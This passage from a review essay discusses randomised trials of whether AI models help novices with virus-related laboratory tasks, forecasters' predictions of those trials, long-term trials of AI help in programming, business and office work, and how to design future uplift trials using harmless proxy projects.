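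About 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image. This could matter because a beginner may not know how to describe what is wrong with a dish of cells but could easily photograph it. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. The researchers could not export files uploaded to Anthropic's Claude, so anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would have been counted as never uploading one.

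Hong and colleagues found no link between success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, and either heavier AI use or uploading more images. This is weak evidence that using the AI more would not have helped. People chose how much to use it, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. The estimate for AI use is also imprecise. With a typical increase in use, the odds of success could have changed by anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise to 2.7 times as high.

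Scores on a pattern-reasoning test, taken at the end of the trial, were more closely related to success. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Prior laboratory experience, which was slight for almost everyone, made no detectable difference.

In exit surveys, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills, such as avoiding contamination or recognising healthy cells, better from demonstrations than from text. That is plausible, since a video can show what someone's hands are doing. The comparison slightly favours YouTube, though, because participants divided their AI use among models from three companies, while YouTube had no comparable rival for laboratory videos.

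Participants in the AI arm became less confident in the models between weeks 2 and 8, while those in the other arm became more confident in them. The two arms reported similar frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' shortcomings rather than to the difficulty of the work.

The order of the tasks could explain part of the decline. In week 2, many participants were still on the warm-up or had just started growing cells. By week 8, they had also asked for help with DNA assembly, where the models' answers were often wrong. Participants in the internet-only arm never saw those answers, so they could still believe that an AI would help. Whatever the cause, satisfaction after a week or two would have poorly predicted how useful people found the AI by the end.

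### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In August 2025, while the trial was still running, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before any of them knew the results. The survey asked each person what share of participants in each arm would complete all three core tasks.

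| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' medians came closest, the virologists' were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. However, the groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant.

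The virologists' main mistake was to expect almost a third of novices to complete the core tasks without AI, nearly five times the actual rate. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a factor of two. If the pooled estimate of about 1.4 is right, the virologists estimated AI's effect more accurately than the superforecasters did.

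Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or causes at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

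The small change makes sense because "human-caused" included accidental leaks, and what a novice can do with a chatbot has little bearing on the chance of an accident in a professional laboratory. The fall may reflect a lower estimate of the risk from amateurs in general rather than a judgement about AI, since forecasters learned that novices did worse than expected even without it.

The forecasters did think a different result would matter. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet-only arm succeeded, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, roughly double the earlier figure. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. Their answers also fell within a much narrower range in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign of growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, and either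 could have narrowed the range.

The forecasters did not expect such a jump soon. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the result they had just seen, and they made them months before anyone published a detailed study of why the AI arm had failed.

### What the conversations with the models revealed

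*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. The researchers rebuilt participants' timelines from the trial's records and read their conversations with the AI models. They looked first at a part of the DNA-assembly task that needs no laboratory skill. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection of DNA and a suitable way to join them. A model with the relevant information should be able to work out these choices, and every later step depends on them.

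By the trial's original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to produce the correct DNA. The other 44 had the right plan by that count but still failed, so the main obstacle would seem to be a lack of hands-on skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the original count was misleading. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that included the correct ones. But according to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, including the four the trial had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but joined them by an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate at the bench would have been 12 out of 56 (21%).

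The AI arm's 77 participants therefore divide as follows:

| What happened in the DNA-assembly task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used an approach that could not work | 31 |
| Used a workable approach but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Almost half of the 65 people who failed were following a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with the 18% who succeeded in the internet-only arm.

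This hypothetical is probably too generous to AI. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the people with a wrong plan would have made some other mistake at the bench. They describe 41% as the highest the success rate might be. Counting only the last attempt may also push the figure up. People who succeeded had no reason to switch plans, but someone who spoiled the right combination through clumsiness might have blamed the plan and switched to a wrong one. That person would count as a planning failure, although the original mistake was at the bench.

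Better advice on DNA assembly would also have had a limited effect on the primary endpoint, which was completing all three core tasks. Only 14 people in the AI arm produced the virus, so even if all of them had assembled the DNA, at most 18% of the arm could have completed all three tasks. That would still have been more than three times the actual rate.

The reanalysis explains why many people in the AI arm failed, but not why they did no better than people without AI. The internet-only arm had to make the same choices using search engines and textbooks, and by the original count it requested correct materials at a similar rate. If people in that arm also used many wrong combinations, the models were about as unreliable a guide as the internet. If they used fewer, the models actively misled people. The figure of 29 workable approaches covers only the AI arm, so it doesn't show which happened.

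Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026, and report that the older ones made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones don't. In their illustration of the DNA task, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and method, while a 2026 model recommends the right ones. The older models also did much worse with badly written prompts, which matters because novices often don't know what information to include.

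From this, Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That seems likely for DNA assembly, where so many people failed because of a bad plan. But they are projecting from the quality of the models' answers, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, or any other laboratory trial of similar length. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the eight-week trial.

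### Missing skill, wrong advice or poor questions?

Three explanations for the weak result have support in the evidence, and they make different predictions about what newer models will do.

One possible explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If this was the main obstacle, better chatbots will help only a little. The 17 people who failed at DNA assembly despite having a workable plan fit this explanation, as does the popularity of YouTube. Cell culture doesn't fit it well. Keeping cells alive depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet-only arm managed it, and AI seemed to help most on this task. AI did worst on the task that included the most computer work. If a lack of hands-on skill were the only obstacle, we would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

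Another explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's two senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have caught the errors, but a novice had little to check the answers against. The transcript study strongly supports this explanation for DNA assembly. If the explanation is right, uplift will grow as the models become more accurate, even if their users learn nothing new.

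The remaining possibility is weak elicitation, meaning that participants did not get the best help the models could give. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The gap is large, though some of it may reflect newer models rather than poor use of them. If weak elicitation is the explanation, the laboratory trial underestimated how much the models of 2025 could have helped someone who knew how to question them, and more than four hours of training might have changed the result.

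The lack of a link between heavy use and success is only weak evidence against this, because people who send more prompts don't necessarily send better ones. Wrong advice and weak elicitation are also hard to separate. If a model answers a well-written question correctly but a vague one incorrectly, the fault lies partly with the model and partly with the user. The finding that older models handled poor prompts badly suggests that this happened often. It also means that newer models could reduce both problems by requiring less skill from the user.

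Bad advice is the best-supported explanation for the failures in DNA assembly, and poor questions probably made it worse. It is harder to explain why more than 80% of the AI arm failed to produce enough virus, because the transcript study's count of workable plans does not cover that task. Some participants never reached it, since they had to succeed at cell culture first. Others may have had a bad plan, or a good plan but too little practice to carry it out. If lack of practice was the main cause, a repeat with 2026 models could show a large improvement in DNA assembly and still leave most novices unable to finish the core tasks.

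## What have long trials of AI help outside biology found?

Researchers outside biology have followed thousands of people who used AI in their ordinary work for weeks or months. In early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. Kenyan entrepreneurs did not detectably benefit, on average, from an AI adviser, and office workers with Microsoft's Copilot spent a little over an hour less per week on email. These trials used models from 2023 to 2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced, so the results are poor evidence about current AI. The trials are more useful for learning what goes wrong when people have to work with or without AI for months.

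### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who maintain open-source software. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. A simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, so everyone did some work with AI and some without.

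The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks took two hours on average, so each developer spent only about 31 hours working on them. On tasks where they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Claude that were then among the best available.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each task. Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long the task would take without AI, and the researchers compared tasks with similar forecasts. They analysed the logarithm of the time taken, which expresses the effect of AI as a percentage of a task's length. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so without the adjustment for difficulty the gap would have been 34%.

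Developers mostly followed the rules on AI use. In screen recordings, the researchers found AI use in three of 54 tasks where it was prohibited, at least one of them apparently by accident. Developers also didn't use AI in about one in six of the recorded tasks that allowed it, so the trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Thirteen tasks went unfinished, seven without AI and six with it. Developers deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. Among developers with no accidental dropouts, the slowdown was 21%, so missing tasks probably don't explain the result.

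The developers did not notice that AI was slowing them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%. A participant's impression of how much AI helped is therefore a poor substitute for a measured endpoint, even if the participant is an expert who has just used it for weeks.

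Becker and colleagues also checked whether practice with Cursor helped. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more experience than that seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the benefits come late. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Although a long trial gives people time to learn, this one was too small to measure how much the learning helps.

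### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, including agents that can program on their own. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, supplying more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

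METR considers both figures unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work the old way. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Others were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

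For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks. If AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, it would save 25% overall. But if the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 14%. The seven are still properly randomized, but they are no longer typical of the developer's work.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI sped people up. The argument is convincing for the missing developers and tasks, but other problems could push the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people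 from taking part, although it believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Even so, the returning developers' result suggests that AI had become more useful to them since early 2025. Its interval overlaps with the original trial's only in the range where tasks took 2% to 9% longer with AI. But the ten developers chose to come back, so they are not a random sample of the original 16, and METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

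METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter, more intense experiments and pay more, which should make people more likely to comply. It could set the tasks itself, so that developers can't choose which to submit. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this last design to reduce selective submission of tasks, but to deter even more developers and have less statistical power. It also plans to rely more on questionnaires, records of how developers already work, and tests of AI agents working alone. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack a randomized comparison. A trial can instead compare two AI models, as METR did in November 2026.

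METR's first suggestion for dealing with people who won't work without AI is to ask them to go without it for less time, which conflicts with the goal of running longer trials.

### Larger trials in software companies

Several companies have randomised developers rather than tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a single programmer working with AI agents, summarises a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. It reports that productivity rose by 26% on average, but that junior developers made most of the gains, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

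*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), another summary of the field experiments at Microsoft and Accenture, gives smaller figures. It reports that developers who received GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Both ranges are below 26%, perhaps because the third company saw a larger gain or because the two summaries draw on different analyses. The researchers who ran the experiments warned that their estimates were imprecise and that many developers had not complied with their assignment.

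Results from other companies also vary. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of newer tools at Microsoft, describes some randomised field experiments that found no significant change in completed pull requests and others that found a significant rise.

The studies may disagree partly because researchers count different things. Becker and colleagues argue that a developer with AI can appear more productive by splitting the same work into more pull requests or writing longer code that does the same thing. Their trial avoided this by defining each task before deciding whether AI was allowed. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used only five. They conclude that AI can help developers, but that the evidence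 does not support a simple answer that holds across settings.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on work that is closer to a long project, because running a business means deciding what to do as well as doing it. They recruited 640 Kenyans with small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food joints, and randomised them individually. The 322 people in the AI arm could message an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the other 318 received a standard business guide. Earlier research had found that people rarely read such guides, but providing one meant that both arms had received help and might feel the same pressure to report good results.

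The study ran from May to November 2023. The entrepreneurs answered three surveys before anyone received the adviser and four over roughly the next two months. Only people who had completed all three early surveys could enter the trial, which removed many of those likely to drop out. Of the 640 entrants, 97% completed all four later surveys, and completion rates in the two arms differed by only about one percentage point. This retention is impressive, but it also means that the results come from unusually dependable people.

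The adviser replied only to phone numbers on a list, so it was easy to keep from the comparison arm. It was harder to keep that arm from using other AI, since 36% of the participants already used ChatGPT at least once a week, as Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix. Almost nine in ten people in the AI arm asked the adviser something, but the typical person who did so sent only eight or nine messages, though one sent 402.

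On average, access to the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that were below and above the median before the trial. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made the weaker businesses perform nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones may have gained more than 15%.

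The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, which chance alone could fairly easily have produced (P = 0.07). The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, so they did not just search the results for a group that showed an effect.

Otis and colleagues have changed their explanation for why struggling entrepreneurs did worse with the adviser. In 2024, they thought these entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. In the journal version, they concluded that struggling and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. When asked what they had changed, 41% of people with weaker businesses and no adviser described discounts or advertising, and the figure was about 12 percentage points higher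 for those with the adviser. Stronger businesses showed no such rise. This fits the idea that struggling entrepreneurs followed generic advice, such as cutting prices, that did not suit them. It doesn't prove it, because nobody randomised which advice people followed.

Novices in a laboratory also have difficulty telling good advice from bad, which probably contributed to the unworkable plans for DNA assembly in the eight-week trial. An AI system that gives both kinds of advice may help people who can tell them apart and harm those who can't.

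### Six months of Copilot in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Within each company, a random subset of participants received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool that works inside email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The companies started at different times from September 2023, and the researchers followed workers for up to 24 weeks. Five of the 66 companies left early, and two others agreed to take part but never carried out the random assignment.

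Using Copilot was optional, and many workers rarely used it. About 10% of those with access never tried it, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% of workers when they first received it and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at some companies to 75% at others, and a worker's company predicted their use better than their previous work habits did. Some workers in the comparison arm obtained Copilot licences anyway, and workers in either arm may also have used ChatGPT.

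Access to Copilot reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7 hours before the trial. This is the average difference between people given access, including those who never opened the tool, and people not given access. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours a week.

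The second estimate is the effect of being assigned Copilot, 1.3 hours, divided by the increase in the share of regular users that assignment caused. The published figures imply an increase of about 36 percentage points, which gives 3.6 hours. This calculation assumes that the whole saving came from those regular users. If occasional users also saved time, the true figure for regular users is lower.

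The time saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, so it was not just a novelty effect. It is less clear what people did with the time. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, and the number of documents they completed barely changed. The researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not tell whether the work had improved.

Time in meetings did not change on average, although people used Copilot most in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion analysis of more than 6,000 workers at 56 companies, found that meeting time fell significantly at some companies and rose significantly at just as many others.

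Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their coworkers' agreement to change how they meet. This idea was hard to test because the trial randomised individuals. Almost every team included people with and without Copilot, and the typical participant had only one close coworker with it. A trial would need to randomise whole teams to show what happens when a whole team adopts AI.

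### Do people keep the skill when they lose the AI?

These trials measured people's work while they still had the AI. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues also tested what people knew without it. Each task lasted only 90 minutes, but the study is relevant to what participants might retain from a longer trial.

Wiles and colleagues studied 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom could not program. One arm received ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it, while the other received training in the public websites that data scientists use. Everyone then attempted two of three data science tasks that were outside a consultant's normal work. People with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on the programming task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Afterwards, both arms answered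 technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the study found no evidence that the people who had used it did better.

The comparison fits three hours of work, but that is too little time to expect much learning. The comparison group also spent those hours practising the same tasks, so similar scores on the final questions do not mean that ChatGPT users learned nothing. Someone who works with an AI system for eight weeks, sees its suggestions fail and tries again has far more chance to learn.

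Dropout may also be a problem, even in short trials. Wiles and colleagues give 573 participants in their abstract but describe a trial involving 986 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work. If all 986 started, about half dropped out of a trial that took only a few hours. The Kenyan trial lost 3% of its participants over two months, so careful recruitment can evidently affect dropout more than a trial's length does.

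Lasting skill matters more for biosecurity if an attacker might lose AI help partway through a project. An attacker with reliable access can ask the AI again instead of remembering its answers. But if an AI company closes their account, or a new version of the model starts refusing their questions, they have to rely on what they have already learned. With little extra work, a long trial could measure what participants have learned by ending with a short practical test that both arms take without AI.

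### Randomising tasks or people

The four main field trials differ most in what the researchers randomised.

| Trial | Unit of randomisation | People | Calendar duration | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Task | 16 | February to June 2025 | 13 tasks unfinished, 24 dropped |
| METR, follow-up | Task | 57 | Began August 2025, reported February 2026 | Developers who declined, tasks held back |
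| Otis and colleagues | Person | 640 | About two months with AI | 3% missed at least one later survey |
| Dillon and colleagues | Person | 7,137 | Up to 24 weeks | Five companies left early |

Becker and colleagues could learn something from only 16 developers because each one worked both with and without AI. A fast developer is fast in both conditions, so differences between people largely cancel out. If eight developers had worked only with AI and the other eight only without it, one unusually fast person could have noticeably changed the result.

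This works when people have many small, separate jobs to do, but not when they have one continuous project, because what happens under one condition carries over into the other. In the eight-week biology trial, for example, someone who had used AI only for cell culture would still have had its help in reaching virus production, and would have remembered what they had learned from it. The trial's main question, whether one person could complete all three core tasks, would also have no clear answer if that person had AI for only some of them.

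Trials of long projects have to randomise people, or teams if participants work together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit according to how participants can affect one another. In RAND's planning exercise, for example, the members of each team worked on one plan, so the team was the right unit. Randomising teams gives fewer independent results than randomising individuals from the same number of participants.

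Refusal to work without AI is also a more serious problem when a trial randomises people rather than tasks. Developers who dislike giving up AI for half of their tasks would have to give it up for all of them if assigned to the arm without it. In a months-long biology trial, such people might not enrol, or might leave after learning they were in the internet-only arm, which would unbalance the arms.

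The eight-week trial, whose participants missed few sessions, showed little sign of this problem. But they were novices in 2025 and had never got used to doing laboratory work with AI. A trial with working biologists who consult AI every day, or with students who have used it throughout their education, could run into the same problem as METR.

Another drawback of randomising people is that it shows the average effect of AI, but not which individuals it helped or harmed. In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 100 strong participants and 100 weak ones. Without AI, 20 of the strong participants and 10 of the weak ones complete the project. With AI, 28 of the strong participants and 2 of the weak ones do. In each arm 30 people succeed, so the risk ratio is 1, even though AI made strong participants 40% more likely to succeed and weak ones 80% less likely.

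If would-be attackers were a similar mixture of strong and weak, the average would still correctly predict how many would succeed. But it would make the risk look dangerously low if most of them were like the strong participants. The Kenyan trial shows that such a pattern can occur in real work, although we can't tell from business owners' results whether it occurs in a laboratory.

To detect whether AI helps people of some ability levels more than others, researchers need to measure ability before they assign people to arms and decide in advance how they will group them by ability. In the eight-week trial, the pattern-reasoning test came too late, because participants' experience of the summer could have affected their scores. Even an earlier test would not have shown whom the AI helped to finish the core tasks, because too few people completed them.

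## Who should take part, and what project should they work on?

No published trial of AI help appears to have asked people to run a laboratory project from start to finish. Active Site's eight-week trial came closest, but it gave participants an equipped and stocked laboratory and a series of separate tasks. A fuller test would also require participants to budget, buy supplies, keep to a schedule and recover from setbacks. It should include people with some laboratory training as well as novices.

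### Turning a dangerous project into a harmless one

Researchers start from a threat model, an account of who might attempt an attack and how. They list the abilities the attacker would need, look for a harmless proxy task that depends on each one, and write down what the proxy leaves out. These omissions limit what anyone can conclude, because a trial measures only how much AI helps with the abilities its proxy requires.

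The table applies these steps to the trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site.

| Ability | How the trial tested it | What the trial left out |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | Participants chose from an inventory | Suppliers, prices and delivery times |
| Setting up a laboratory | Not tested | Finding space, choosing equipment and keeping it working |
| Laboratory technique | Five hands-on tasks | Some of the real difficulty, especially in DNA assembly |
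| Joining the steps | Not tested | Carrying results and mistakes from one step to the next |
| Planning | Participants chose which available task to work on | A budget, and control over when each task opened |
| Finding out what went wrong | Unlimited attempts, with DNA test results within a day | Arranging and paying for tests |
| Getting help from people | Participants could read online forums but not post | Advice from strangers, colleagues or hired specialists |

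Separating the steps made the trial less realistic but more informative. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so people who had failed at DNA assembly could still attempt it. If participants had needed to use DNA they had assembled themselves, 127 of the 153 would never have reached that task, and the trial would have shown very little about it.

The missing abilities could bias the result in either direction. If AI is good at comparing suppliers and drawing up schedules, leaving those jobs out understates its help. But if most people in both arms would have given up while trying to equip a laboratory, leaving that step out overstates AI's help, because even a large benefit on the later tasks would produce few extra finished projects.

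A substitute task can also test the right ability but be too hard or too easy. Even after consulting experts and running pilot tests, Hong and colleagues found that DNA assembly and virus production were much harder for novices than expected, and cell culture was easier. They suggest larger pilots for future trials.

One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed another check: asking specialists and decision-makers before the trial how good the proxy is and what each possible result would imply. This would make it harder for people to call the proxy unrealistic only after seeing a result they disliked. The same interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others. Active Site modelled only one route.

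### Separate tasks, written plans or a complete project

Researchers can give participants separate laboratory tasks, as Active Site did, or ask them for a written plan, as RAND did in 2023. They could also have participants carry out a complete but harmless project.

| Ability | Separate laboratory tasks | Written plan | Complete harmless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | Yes | No | Yes |
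| Budgeting | No | On paper | Yes |
| Scheduling | Partly | On paper | Yes |
| Purchasing | No | On paper | Yes |
| Recovery from setbacks | Technical failures only | Only if researchers invent some | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | No | On paper | No |

Only the complete project fully tests budgeting, scheduling, purchasing and recovery from setbacks. A participant who only writes a plan can allow two weeks for a job that takes six and never find out. Graders may catch the mistake, but the participant doesn't have to deal with the consequences.

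A planning exercise could test recovery from setbacks more cheaply than a laboratory project if the researchers announced setbacks during the exercise. They might tell every team in week three that a supplier had cancelled an order, then grade the revised plans. But an expert would have to judge whether each revision would have worked, whereas a laboratory participant can find out by trying it.

Written plans remain useful for questions that harmless projects can't answer, such as whether AI helps people hide their work or obtain supplies that sellers might refuse them. Neither problem comes up when the product is legal, because the maker has no reason to hide it or suppliers to refuse the order.

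### What a six-month project could look like

Suppose 150 people each have 24 weeks to make an existing cheesemaking enzyme with a harmless microbe. A participant succeeds by delivering three consecutive batches that an outside laboratory finds strong and pure enough.

Each participant starts with a bare bench, basic safety equipment and $10,000 of credit in a catalogue that the researchers run. The catalogue has realistic prices and delivery times of two days to four weeks. Participants decide what to buy, what to rent and when to pay for a test. They submit a budget and schedule in week 2 and update both every month, so the researchers can see how they respond when something goes wrong. Because the researchers run the catalogue, they can keep unsafe items out of it and record every order.

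Some setbacks would happen naturally, and the researchers could add two more so that everyone faced some of the same problems. In week 8, every outstanding order might arrive two weeks late, and in week 14 a commonly used item might go out of stock. Fixed dates are better than introducing a setback when each person reaches a certain stage. If AI helped more people reach that stage, more people in the AI arm would face the setback, which would penalise them for their progress.

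If everyone spent their full credit, purchases would cost $1.5 million, on top of the $3.8 million to $5.7 million estimated earlier for a 24-week version of Active Site's trial. The researchers could recover some of this by reusing equipment.

The trial would also be easier to run because the project is harmless. The ordinary versions of AI models would probably answer most questions about making a food enzyme, so participants would not need restricted-access versions without safeguards. They could ask the models for help from home, as people do in real projects.

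The main drawback is that making a food enzyme requires different laboratory skills from making a virus. The results would be good evidence about whether AI helps people manage a long project, but weaker evidence about whether it helps them with the techniques an attacker would need. Repeating Active Site's tasks with the same models would provide more evidence about those techniques.

### What researchers say about recruiting participants

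Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews for RAND in July and August 2025. They started with the researchers behind published human uplift trials and asked them to suggest others. They approached 53 people, and 16 took part. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two people independently coded each transcript by theme.

The interviews were a good way to learn about problems that published papers leave out. Three of the 16 studies discussed were not expected to be made public. But only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings offer little evidence about how companies run their own trials. The group was also close-knit. Two people who wrote the interview study, including Hong, also worked on Active Site's trial.

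Interviewees said that researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals whose motives and constraints differ from attackers'. They also said that some other participants cost too much to recruit. One interviewee wanted to know how AI affects legal work but studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

Paying participants who stand in for attackers can make them more persistent, but it can't give them an attacker's motives. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. A large bonus for finishing the project itself might bring participants' determination closer to an attacker's, but it would also give those in the internet-only arm a stronger reason to cheat by using AI.

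### Novices, experts or small teams?

Although 84% of Active Site's novices scored 10 or lower on a 30-point survey of biology experience, they were not typical members of the public, because 82% came from scientific or technical fields.

Novices are much easier to recruit than specialists, and their skills vary less, so a trial needs fewer of them to detect a given effect. There are also far more novices than experts, so even a small chance of success for each could matter.

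Critics reply that the people who have attempted biological attacks often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum's biological attacks caused no known deaths, however, which shows that training is not enough. A group like Aum, with money and some expertise but unsolved practical problems, might gain more from AI than a complete beginner would.

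In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) also expect the benefit to depend on who is using the AI. They think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because that training helps them ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups could combine AI advice with their members' skills and equipment. These predictions are plausible but mostly untested in laboratories.

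The dispute depends on how much more likely experts are to succeed than non-experts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. That gives about 300 would-be attackers without doctorates and, on average, 0.2 with one. For the two groups to pose equal risks, an attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as one without.

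Suppose that, on average, 0.2 experts and 300 novices make an attempt. If an expert has one chance in ten of succeeding and a novice has one in a million, experts account for nearly all the expected successes (0.02, compared with 0.0003 for novices). If a novice's chance is instead one in a thousand, novices account for 0.3 expected successes and pose the greater risk. AI that doubled everyone's chances would add most of the new successes to whichever group already had more expected successes.

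The novice baseline therefore matters even to someone who thinks experts are more dangerous. Forecasters also disagreed about it before the trial, as the wide range of forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues shows. Righetti argues in his post for METR that a known baseline makes later results easier to interpret, which seems right. But this baseline covers three core tasks with the materials provided, so a novice's chance of completing a whole weapons project in the same time is probably much lower.

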